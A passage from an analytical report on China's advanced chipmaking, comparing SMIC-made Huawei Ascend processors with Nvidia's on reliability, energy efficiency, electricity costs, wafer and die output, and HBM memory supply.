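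The trenches are also wider at the top than at the bottom, so neighbouring wires are closest at the top. Beyer and colleagues found that the top surface is the weakest part of this kind of insulation, because polishing leaves scratches, particles and traces of copper there. *Copper-Line Topology Impact on the Reliability of SiOCH Low-k*, a study of 45 nm wiring, identifies the shape of the wires and how evenly they are spaced as among the main influences on lifetime.

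Neither feature proves that N+3 chips wear out early. The STEEL Team and colleagues did not stress any wires until they failed, and SMIC could have compensated with better insulation or more careful polishing. No lifetime tests of N+3 wiring appear to be public, so nobody outside SMIC and its customers can compare its reliability with N6's.

### Trading performance for reliability

A chipmaker that doubts its margins can sell chips with more room for error, a practice called guard-banding. One way is to rate the chip at a lower clock speed than it can reach when new. Transistors slow down as they age because they gradually need a higher voltage to switch, and a slower clock gives them time to finish switching. *When front-end-of-line and back-end-of-line reliability meet*, an article by imec researchers in Semiconductor Digest, explains that engineers used to plan for an average shift of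 50 millivolts in that voltage. In very small transistors the shift varies from one to the next, so the guard-band has to cover the largest shifts.

Another way is to supply more voltage than a new chip needs, so that its transistors stay fast enough as they age. The chip then uses more power and runs hotter, which speeds up electromigration. The higher voltage also strengthens the electric field across every gap, so a chipmaker whose chips have narrow or uneven gaps can't raise the voltage as much.

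If the insulation is the weak point, the voltage has to go down instead. When a 10 nm gap shrinks to 9 nm, the supply must fall by 10%, from 0.75 to 0.675 volts, to keep the electric field the same. The transistors then switch more slowly. Wider spacing avoids this slowdown but makes the chip larger. Chan and Kahng calculated that 5% more space between wires in 2011 technology would make them last 20% longer. Their own proposal needs less area. It moves short stretches of wire edge by 4 nm, only where a via is too close, and they calculated that this would make the wires last 9 to 10% longer.

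The size of SMIC's guard-bands is not public. The STEEL Team and colleagues report that two of the three kinds of processor core in the Kirin 9030 Pro failed to hold their rated top speeds, and suggest that thermal, power or stability limits were the cause. An overheating phone would behave the same way, so the result is weak evidence about margins and no evidence about wear.

### Failures in large clusters

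A type of fault that a phone owner might see once in several years can stop a large AI cluster several times a day. Thousands of processors training one model work in step, so a single failure usually halts them all. If failures are independent, the average time between failures in the cluster is the average time to failure for one processor divided by the number of processors.

Figures from Nvidia-based clusters fit this rule well. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 processors, and cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) collects figures for two other cluster sizes. The last column shows the number of processors multiplied by the time between failures.

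| Processors | Time between failures | Processor-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 504 (observed) | 3.2 days | 39,000 |
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 49,000 |
| 100,000 (projected) | 30 minutes | 50,000 |
| 131,072 (projected) | 14 minutes | 31,000 |

The clusters differ in size by a factor of 260, but they all average one failure per processor every 3.5 to 6 years. These failures include much more than worn-out chips. One breakdown in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* attributes 30% of failures to processors and the links between them, 17% to their memory, and 41% to software and networks.

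Suppose a cluster has 10,000 processors, each processor accounts for one failure every 40,000 hours, and each recovery takes 20 minutes. The cluster stops every 4 hours and loses 8% of its time. If less reliable chips doubled the number of failures in the 30% share, it would stop about every 3 hours and lose 11%. Slower chips can do more harm. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950 does arithmetic at roughly half the speed of Nvidia's H100. A cluster that used twice as many chips to compensate would stop every 2 hours and lose 17% of its time, even if each chip were as reliable as Nvidia's.

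Operators also lose the work done since they last saved the model, and saving more often takes time. In an extreme case, failures took up 56% of the training time for Meta's OPT-175B model, according to a survey cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026).

Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong results. Meta found such silent errors on about 1 in 1,000 of its machines, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*. A chip whose timing margins are too thin could fail this way, and operators would find the errors much harder to catch than a crash.

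### Ascend chips in use

In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend AI chips and had run into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference (running a finished model). Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese chips had problems with stability, slow connections between chips and weaker software. Any of these could ruin a training run, and the report did not establish how much each one mattered.

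In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) ran two large models on one machine with 16 Ascend 910 processors. Under sustained load, the processors sometimes reported that an instruction had tried to use an out-of-range memory address, and the program crashed. To get the models working, Yu had to make twelve changes to Huawei's inference software and use a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it after a crash. Both models eventually ran correctly.

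Yu mainly blames immature software. The crashes depended on the load and on the shapes of the data, which suggests errors in Huawei's library of basic operations. A worn wire would be more likely to cause trouble repeatedly on the same processor, whatever program it ran. But Yu could not isolate the bug, so a hardware cause remains possible. Sixteen processors running inference are also too few to estimate a failure rate for training clusters.

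Crash counts alone can't separate the two causes. *Leto* (2026) reports that ByteDance fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs by restarting on the same hardware, while the figure was 73% in a study of 256 processors. Even a hardware fault may lie outside the chip. *L4* (2025) found that network faults were the most common hardware cause of failed training jobs on one large platform.

The chips' origin and age are a further problem. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC-made logic dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025. DeepSeek's difficulties that year may therefore have had nothing to do with SMIC's manufacturing. The Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, but its mass production began only in early 2026, so even the oldest of these chips have had less than a year to wear out.

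To judge how reliable SMIC's chips are, outsiders would need to know how many Ascend chips operators replace each month, broken down by factory, age and cause. Yu, Epoch AI and the Financial Times don't provide these figures. An availability figure from Huawei for a whole cluster would not be enough, because spare processors and quick restarts can keep a cluster running while many of its chips fail.

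## Slower and less efficient chips: the cost in use

A chip made with an older process costs more to use. It does less work per second than a newer chip of the same size and uses more electricity for the same work. This shortens battery life in phones, and it means data centres need more machines and have larger power bills.

### Why an older process uses more energy

A transistor passes on a signal by charging or discharging the wires and gates connected to it. Capacitance measures how much charge they hold per volt. Charging them and emptying them again takes this much energy from the power supply:

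energy per switching cycle = capacitance × voltage²

A chip's switching power is that energy multiplied by the clock speed and by the share of the chip that switches in each clock cycle. Idle transistors also leak a little current, which adds to the chip's total power use.

Low density raises capacitance. Epoch AI puts the density of TSMC's N3P process at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, twice that of N+3. A circuit spread over twice the area has wires about 1.4 times as long, and a wire's capacitance grows with its length. Long wires also need repeaters, extra transistors that refresh the signal. According to the STEEL Team and colleagues, wires and repeaters use a large share of the energy in a modern processor core.

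Voltage has a stronger effect because energy rises with its square. Transistors switch faster at a higher voltage, so a process with weaker transistors needs more voltage to reach the same clock speed. If it needs 0.825 volts instead of 0.75, each cycle takes 21% more energy. With 10% more capacitance as well, the increase is 33%.

Operators can recover some of the lost efficiency by running chips more slowly at a lower voltage. Nvidia's guide to managing data-centre power describes one setting for the highest speed and another for the most work per watt. But operators who run chips more slowly need more of them to do the same work, and China is short of advanced chips. Chinese operators therefore have a reason to run theirs fast, even though this wastes electricity.

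Low density also limits what a core can do in each clock cycle. With more transistors in the same area, designers can build cores that work on more instructions at once and store more data nearby.

### Huawei's phone chip against Apple's

The STEEL Team and colleagues compare the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro with other companies' cores on integer work, the whole-number calculations that most everyday software relies on. Speeds in the table are relative to Huawei's core.

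| Core | Speed | Speed per clock cycle | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's fastest core | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 W |
| Apple efficiency core | 1.2 | not given | 1 W |
| Apple M1 fast core (2020) | 1.57 | 1.35 | about 4.5 W |
| Arm C1 Ultra | 2.0 | 1.45 | not given |
| Apple M5 fast core | 2.7 | 1.60 | not given |

Apple's efficiency core does 5.4 times as much work per watt as Huawei's fastest core, but this comparison is harsh because Huawei's core is built for speed and Apple's for low power, and any core becomes less efficient near its top speed. Apple's M1 is a fairer comparison because it draws about the same power as Huawei's core. The M1 is 57% faster, although Apple released it five years before Huawei's chip.

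Huawei's core design probably explains more of the M1's lead than SMIC's manufacturing does. The M1 does 35% more work per clock cycle, which mostly reflects Apple's design. The remaining 16% comes from a faster clock at the same power, which owes more to TSMC's N5 process. This split is rough, because Apple's design needed the extra transistors that N5 made room for, and a core's design also affects how fast its clock can run.

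Huawei's smaller cores also suggest that the process wasn't the only cause of the changes in efficiency, since a change of process alone would have affected them more evenly. All of them moved from N+2 to N+3, but on integer work the smallest cores became 45% more efficient, while the middle cores became 7% less efficient because their power use rose faster than their speed.

SMIC's process may limit Huawei in another way. The STEEL Team and colleagues found only one kind of standard cell in the chip, with two fins per transistor. TSMC's N6 also offers cells with three fins, which take up more room but drive signals more strongly. Designers use them where a signal would otherwise arrive late. Without that option, Huawei may have to raise the voltage of a whole core to speed up a few slow paths.

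These measurements all concern the gap to the frontier. Measuring the power penalty at the same density would require the same core built on both N+3 and N6, and no such pair appears to be public. Wires should be about equally long on both because the dimensions are so similar, so any difference in power would come mainly from the transistors and the resistance of the narrower wires.

### AI processors

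Engineers rate AI chips in PFLOPS, or thousands of trillions of arithmetic operations per second. The rating depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number, because arithmetic on shorter numbers is faster. Epoch AI puts Huawei's Ascend 950 at half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. That comparison is for 8-bit arithmetic, at which the 950DT version reaches 1 PFLOPS. At 4 bits, the 950DT reaches 2 PFLOPS and Nvidia's B300 reaches 13.5, which is 6.75 times as many.

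Huawei's own specifications are lower. Huawei rates an eight-chip server at 12.48 PFLOPS at 4 bits, or 1.56 per chip, and a 64-chip cabinet works out at 1.78 per chip. At 8 bits, each chip in these machines has 41% to 46% of the performance of an H100.

Much of the 6.75-fold lead comes from size. The B300 has two logic dies of about 850 mm² each, while the 950DT has two of about 400 mm², so the B300 has about 2.1 times as much logic silicon. TSMC makes the B300's dies on a refined version of N5, which is about 1.2 times as dense as N+3. The B300 therefore has about 2.6 times as many logic transistors. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes from the design, the clock speed and the power supplied to the chip.

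Nvidia's design has an especially large effect at 4 bits. Nvidia says its GB300 system does 4-bit arithmetic 1.5 times as fast as the GB200, even though TSMC makes the chips for both on the same process. A comparison at 4 bits therefore favours Nvidia more than one at 8 or 16 bits would.

The B300's memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, is only twice the 950DT's, at 8 terabytes per second compared with 4. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic when a chatbot writes its answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has published no price, so these ratios could easily change.

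### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes a system with 384 Ascend 910C chips in 12 racks and network switches in four more. Nvidia's comparable GB200 rack has 72 chips. Each Ascend is about a third as fast as an Nvidia chip, but the CloudMatrix has more than five times as many chips, so it delivers 300 PFLOPS at 16 bits, compared with 180 for the Nvidia rack.

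The CloudMatrix is spread over 16 racks, so it has to send its data through optical fibre, using 6,912 transceivers to turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022 but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, that system was too expensive, used too much power and was unreliable.

The CloudMatrix draws 559 kW and the Nvidia rack 145 kW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The Nvidia rack is 2.3 times as efficient, though Patel and colleagues put the ratio at about 2.5. Because most 910Cs used TSMC dies, the gap reflects an older TSMC process, Huawei's design and the system's many optical links rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

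Systems built with the Ascend 950, which relies more on SMIC, are further behind. The table combines the figures above with ratings from Nvidia's *DGX B300* page and an Nvidia datasheet for the eight-chip server. The 135 kW rating for the GB300 rack comes from the server maker Lenovo.

| Huawei system | Nvidia system | Precision | Nvidia's lead in arithmetic per watt | Nvidia's lead in bandwidth per watt |
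|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384, 559 kW | GB200 rack, 145 kW | 16-bit | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Eight-chip server, 14.5 kW | DGX B300, 14 kW | 4-bit | 9.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Atlas 950 cabinet, 100 kW | GB300 rack, 135 kW | 4-bit | 7.0 times | 1.7 times |

The change from 16 bits to 4 explains part of the jump from 2.3 to 7. Nvidia's published 8-bit speed may assume sparsity, a technique that skips multiplications by zero. If it does, Nvidia's lead over the Atlas cabinet at 8 bits is about 4.5 times, and if it does not, the lead is about 9 times. Nvidia labels the speed as excluding sparsity, but it is exactly half the sparse 4-bit figure, so the label is probably a mistake.

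Huawei's newer system also seems to be less energy-efficient than its older one. The Atlas 950 cabinet delivers 0.31 PFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic per kilowatt, compared with 0.54 for the CloudMatrix. The move from TSMC to SMIC may be one reason. Another is that Huawei devoted part of the new chip to low-precision arithmetic and to making it easier to program.

All these figures are ratings rather than measurements, and Huawei's may include a large reserve. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* describes a card that uses a related chip, the 950PR, and reaches 1.56 PFLOPS at 4 bits on 600 watts. The eight-chip server has a limit of 1,800 watts per chip for the same speed, though that also covers faster memory, fans and main processors. But even the card alone does only a third as much arithmetic per watt as Nvidia's entire server.

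Huawei's next system is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which according to Epoch AI will connect up to 8,192 chips. Huawei's product page lists only versions with 64 and 1,024 chips. The 8,192-chip version would fill 128 cabinets, draw 12.8 MW and deliver about 14,600 PFLOPS at 4 bits. Fourteen GB300 racks would deliver slightly more while drawing 1.9 MW.

Adding up the chips' ratings also assumes that the network can keep them all busy. Inside an Nvidia rack, any chip can send data to any other at full speed, even if all of them do so at once. Epoch AI explains that Huawei can't do this for 8,192 chips, so data going to a distant chip has to cross links that many other chips share. The SuperPoD works best when software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. It could suit mixture-of-experts models, which divide a neural network into many parts and use only a few for each word, because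 the messages between those parts are small.

Software also affects how much of the rated speed customers get. Yu points out that Huawei's version of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, replaces large parts of the original and has only some of its features. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had earlier judged the Ascend 910B's real improvement over the first Ascend 910 to be smaller than the 25% increase in theoretical speed.

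Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* reports contrary evidence from a Huawei paper about running the DeepSeek-R1 model on a CloudMatrix. For each unit of rated speed, the system produced more text per second than Nvidia chips did with SGLang, a common program for running language models. One of Huawei's scientists said the paper was meant to build confidence in Chinese chips. The result concerns how fully the chips were used, not how much energy they needed. To match Nvidia's chips on energy, the CloudMatrix would have to produce at least 2.3 times as much text per unit of rated speed as they do.

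Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, will probably widen the gap. Epoch AI's comparisons imply about 35 PFLOPS at 4 bits for each chip, and Nvidia rates a rack of 72 at 227 kW. At those figures, the rack would do about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per watt as the GB300 rack and nearly ten times as much as the Atlas 950 cabinet. Nvidia claims 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation, but most of that gain would have to come from faster memory, networking and software.

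### A year's electricity

One GB300 rack makes a convenient unit for comparing power bills. Matching its 4-bit arithmetic takes 9.5 Atlas 950 cabinets, while matching its memory bandwidth takes only 2.25. The calculation is:

yearly bill = rated power × share of rated power used × facility overhead × 8,760 hours × price

SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* puts power draw during AI training at more than 80% of rated power, so the table uses 80%. Facility overhead covers cooling and other losses. *Integrated Design Principles*, from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, gives an overhead factor of about 1.1 for liquid-cooled sites.

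The lower price, 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, is what some Chinese provinces reportedly offer to data centres that use Chinese chips. It includes a 50% discount, so the full price would be 11.2 cents.

| | Electricity per year | Bill at 5.6 cents | Bill at 11.2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GB300 rack | 1.0 GWh | $58,000 | $117,000 |
| Huawei, equal memory bandwidth | 1.7 GWh | $97,000 | $194,000 |
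| Huawei, equal 4-bit arithmetic | 7.3 GWh | $409,000 | $817,000 |

If memory bandwidth limits performance, the discount more than offsets Huawei's disadvantage. The operator pays $97,000, compared with $117,000 for an Nvidia rack at full price. If arithmetic speed limits performance, the operator still pays 3.5 times as much as an Nvidia user paying full price. In an older building with an overhead of 1.5, every bill would be 36% higher.

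Buying the additional chips costs more than the extra electricity to run them, even at the full electricity price. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the Ascend chips in 9.5 cabinets cost about $12 million, compared with $2.9 million for the 72 Nvidia chips. Over five years, the extra electricity for Huawei's chips adds $1.8 million at the discounted electricity price or $3.5 million at the full price.

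### Who pays for the waste

According to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025), Chinese provinces began discounting electricity for AI companies that use Chinese-made chips after Beijing's September 2025 ban on certain Nvidia chips raised electricity costs at Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*, which draws on the same Financial Times report, adds that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were halving the price and offering cash that could cover about a year of a data centre's running costs.

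Switching chips reportedly raised data centres' power use by 30 to 50%. That is far less than the ratios in the tables, because the companies had been using Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed to comply with US export rules. With electricity at half price, the companies pay 25 to 35% less for it than before, and the provinces bear the cost of the less efficient chips.

### When power runs short

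Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of chips but not of power. The national figures support this. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). It plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity by 2030, which is a huge addition even though two-thirds of it is to be renewable, and wind and solar plants produce much less over a year than their capacity suggests.

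Huawei's chips need very little of China's electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million of them in 2026. If each one drew as much power as a chip in the Atlas 950 cabinet, they would use about 18 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 0.2% of China's generation. Matching the rated 8-bit speed of Nvidia's entire 2026 output with the same chips would take about 470 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 4.5%. That would strain the grid, but the supply of chips would limit China long before the supply of electricity did.

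Demand is growing quickly, though. Chinese computing centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, and the National Energy Administration expects them to use 800 billion by 2030, about 6% of the national total, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say*. The government's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 is the first to include AI's demand for power, according to DIGITIMES's *China makes AI power a national priority in new five-year energy plan* (2026).

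Operators can also adjust their demand to suit the grid. Yicai Global reports that 11 computing centres in northern Hebei freed more than 100 MW within about ten minutes during an evening peak in August 2026. In Shandong and Sichuan, wind and solar plants sometimes produce so much in the afternoon that the price of power falls below zero. A data centre can move non-urgent work to those hours.

Grid connections are a harder problem. Data centres already use more than 10% of the electricity in northern Hebei, and a grid researcher there told Yicai that a new high-voltage connection takes at least three to five years. Cheaper electricity doesn't solve this for an operator with a fixed connection, because every inefficient chip takes up power that a better one could have used. At such a site, Atlas 950 cabinets would deliver about a seventh of the 4-bit arithmetic of GB300 racks and 60% of the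 memory bandwidth.

The largest sites would be the hardest to match. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest in operation, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW. If GB300 racks filled a site of that size, Huawei would need about 7,300 MW in one place to match the site's 4-bit arithmetic, roughly nine times the average demand of San Diego. China could spread the machines over several provinces. That would work well for answering users' questions, which separate sites can do independently, but much less well for training a single model, which requires the chips to exchange data constantly.

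## How many chips can be made: scanners, wafers and memory

Multiple patterning reduces a factory's output as well as raising its costs, because every extra exposure takes up scanner time that another wafer could have used. If the scanners are the busiest machines in the factory, its output is:

wafers per month = scanner hours × wafers per hour / exposures per wafer

### Scanner time

Suppose a factory has ten immersion scanners. Each runs 80% of the time, or 584 hours a month, and exposes 275 wafers an hour, so the ten make about 1.6 million exposures a month. ASML estimated in 2016 that a 7 nm process without EUV would need 34 exposures per wafer. At that rate, the factory could make about 47,000 wafers a month. If the number of exposures per wafer rose by half, to 51, output would fall by a third, to about 31,500, and the factory would need five more scanners to make up the loss.

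A denser process can therefore reduce the number of transistors a factory makes. SMIC's projected N+4 process would fit about 22% more transistors on a wafer than N+3. But if each wafer needed 51 exposures instead of 34, the ten scanners would produce 19% fewer transistors a month. Fifty-one is a pessimistic figure for N+4, but about seven extra exposures would be enough to cancel the gain in density.

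Scanners run below their rated speed because factories stop them to change masks and run test wafers. At half the rated speed, making 60,000 wafers a month would take about 25 scanners if each wafer needs 34 exposures, or 38 if it needs 51. China has roughly 350 immersion scanners. Many make memory or less advanced chips, and some don't align layers accurately enough for N+3, but scanners alone probably don't limit SMIC's output. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that even ASML's older NXT:1980 machines can make 7 nm-class chips, and probably denser ones if the factory can accept low speed and yield.

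The same formula applies to etching, deposition and inspection tools, and the scarcest tool limits the output of the whole line. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts in early 2026 that the company had bought some key machines before it could get the supporting equipment. He expected that some of those machines might not go into production that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*.

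### SMIC's advanced capacity

Outside estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues estimate it at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Their estimate, which they call conservative, covers all capacity at 7 nm and below.

Some later figures are lower and others are higher. In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that China was starting fewer than 20,000 wafers a month on 7 nm and 5 nm-class processes, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030. The bank UBS gave 30,000 to 50,000 for 2025 and a target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware, which reports both sets of figures, takes UBS's to include 28 nm and 22 nm processes, which would leave much less for 7 nm. But UBS's wording is ambiguous and could refer to capacity added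 during the year.

Nikkei's figure is for wafers started, while Patel and colleagues' is for capacity, which may explain part of the gap between them. A line waiting for its last few machines could be counted in capacity but not in wafers started.

SMIC's figures offer a rough check on the targets. Zhao expected the company to add about 40,000 300 mm wafers a month of capacity during 2026 across all its processes. In the second quarter it added about 8,000, according to the trade site AnySilicon. Going from 20,000 advanced wafers a month to 100,000 would take two years of SMIC's planned expansion, leaving none of the new capacity for its other customers. SMIC also has little spare capacity to convert. TrendForce reports that it used 93.7% of its capacity that quarter and wants to keep about 5% free for research.

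Nikkei's target therefore depends on other factories. TrendForce (2025) cites a Financial Times report that three plants would be dedicated to Huawei's AI chips, with the first due to start by the end of 2025 and the other two in 2026. Once fully running, the three plants could together make more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time of the report. According to the same report, SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026.

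Even the higher estimates are small by world standards. The industry association SEMI estimated that global capacity for chips at 7 nm and below was 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 and expects it to reach 1.4 million in 2028, according to SMM's *SEMI*. If growth is steady, SMIC's 60,000 would be 5 to 6% of the 2026 total. TSMC's newest process alone will reach 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026).

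### From wafer to processor

Some dies on a wafer never become part of a finished processor, because the factory scraps those that fail their tests and the packaging plant ruins others when joining them to each other and to their memory. The table shows these losses for one wafer of each of two Huawei chips, both of which have two logic dies. It uses Epoch AI's assumed defect density of 0.26 per square centimetre and its packaging yield of 80%.

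| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each logic die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Die sites per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Die yield | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies | 14 | 51 |
| Complete pairs | 7 | 25 |
| Finished processors | 6 | 20 |

At 0.09 defects per square centimetre, the example value for a factory with better tools, about 70% of the 400 mm² dies would work and a wafer would provide 40 processors. The higher defect density halves the output per wafer. If extra exposures also cut the number of wafers by a third, the factory would make a third as many processors as the one with better tools.

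At 20 processors per wafer, every 1,000 wafers a month could supply 240,000 Ascend 950s a year, and more if Huawei sells dies with a few faulty cores. SMIC could make millions of these processors if it gave Huawei's AI chips a large share of its production lines. According to Patel and colleagues, it gave them a fairly small share in 2025 because phone chips yield better and made more business sense.

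### Dies and memory from abroad

Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 are a very poor measure of what China could make by itself, because Huawei had a large supply of dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and that it had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI says that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo.

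Those dies could have supplied every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Of the 2025 chips, 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each and most of the rest were 910Bs with one, which makes about 1.5 million dies. The 2024 chips, mostly 910Bs, needed another 500,000 to 750,000. If packaging ruined a fifth of the dies, Huawei used 2.5 to 2.8 million in total.

SMIC also made some Ascend dies, but nobody outside the companies knows how many. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could make enough dies for about a million 910Cs in 2025. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs. He also cites the US Commerce Department's estimate that China would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025.

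China's own memory production was an even tighter limit, but foreign memory made up for the shortage. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of HBM in December 2024, just before the US controls on it took full effect, according to Patel and colleagues. China obtained 13 million stacks from all suppliers, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips, which use eight each. Huawei could therefore increase its shipments by almost 60% in 2025, even though China made hardly any HBM that year.

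Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had about 2.8 million stacks left from the stockpile at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and estimates that production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million of them, including those lost in packaging. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use all the remaining stacks in 2026, which would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

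### Memory without EUV

HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. A DRAM chip stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. These memory cells form a regular grid, which suits the long parallel lines that SAQP produces, and memory makers have used SAQP for years.

The recent DRAM generations are named, in order, 1x, 1y, 1z, 1α, 1β and 1γ. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) explains that the American company Micron reached 1β with immersion scanners and SAQP, and introduced EUV at 1γ, for a single layer. That layer is probably one of the sets of contacts inside the cell, which must reach the transistor without touching the control line buried next to it.

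CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produces mostly 1z-class chips and is working on 1α. It could follow Micron's route for another two generations before it badly needs EUV. After that, Zakaria expects progress to stall. He cites estimates that EUV removes 20 to 30% of the process steps at advanced nodes and improves yield by 3 to 5%.

Up to 1β, then, lacking EUV doesn't put CXMT at a disadvantage to a company that chose not to use it. But Wang, Xie and Patel calculate in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (2026) that a bit of DDR5, the current standard memory for computers, costs CXMT over 30% more to make than it costs Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron. Most of the difference comes from CXMT's lag behind the frontier, since its rivals use denser processes. Lower yield probably adds to it. Mature 1z production yields 85 to 90%, and Wang and colleagues suspect CXMT is still below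 that.

Other equipment matters less than it might seem. The holes for the capacitors are at least 40 times as deep as they are wide, and cutting them takes specialised etching tools that the United States restricts. Zakaria thinks Chinese toolmakers can already supply good enough substitutes. He attributes CXMT's trouble with a new type of transistor gate to inexperience with the process.

### Why stacks multiply losses

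An HBM stack has 8, 12 or more DRAM dies on top of a base die, which carries signals in and out. Vertical wires run through the dies and connect them. One bad die can spoil the whole stack, so if the factory stacks dies without testing them:

stack yield = (die yield × bonding yield per layer)ⁿ

Even if bonding is perfect, every die in a memory stack must work, so the stack yield is the die yield raised to the power of the number of layers. A die yield of 90% gives a stack yield of 43% for 8 layers and 28% for 12. At a die yield of 35%, only about one 8-layer stack in 4,400 would work.

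Memory makers avoid this by testing the dies first and stacking only the good ones. The die yield then counts once, and only the bonding losses multiply:

share of dies that end up in working stacks = die yield × (bonding yield per layer)ⁿ

Wang and colleagues model CXMT's 8-layer HBM3 with a die yield of 35% and a stacking yield of 70%, for an overall yield of about 25%. A stacking yield of 70% over eight layers means each layer succeeds 95.6% of the time. At that rate, 12 layers would give a stacking yield of 59% and an overall yield of about 20%. Wang and colleagues also expect taller stacks to do worse, partly because the dies warp and crack. In their model, CXMT loses far more dies before stacking than during it, although they call stacking its main obstacle.

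Recent reports fit this estimate. CXMT began making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, by August 2026, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late October, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that as little as 20% of the output was usable (*China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). According to Popa's (2026) account of the Reuters report, *CXMT to start AI memory production as only 20% to 30% of chips work*, the yield was 20 to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, and CXMT planned limited production within two months. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

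If those yields cover the whole process, CXMT would get about three 8-layer stacks from 100 die sites, and SK Hynix almost nine. CXMT also has a commercial reason to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and ordinary DRAM is more profitable during the current memory shortage. CXMT's prospectus for its stock-market listing doesn't mention HBM.

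CXMT therefore has plenty of wafers but uses few of them for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect its total capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000. They expect HBM's share to grow as the government presses for more:

| End of year | CXMT wafers a month for HBM |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

The next generation, HBM4, will also need better base dies. CXMT could make them on a memory process, but Zakaria estimates this would reduce bandwidth by about 10%. The leading suppliers use logic processes, some at 5 nm or below. CXMT could probably get 12 nm base dies, which work but use more power.

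Buyers already feel the shortage. HBM from unofficial channels can cost Chinese firms several times the normal price, according to Popa. In September 2026, Huawei and three other Chinese companies raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50%.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year. It added up how many chips each source of memory could support. The last column of the table shows the chips in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing each chip's rated speed by that of Nvidia's H100.

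| Chip | Memory | Processors | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
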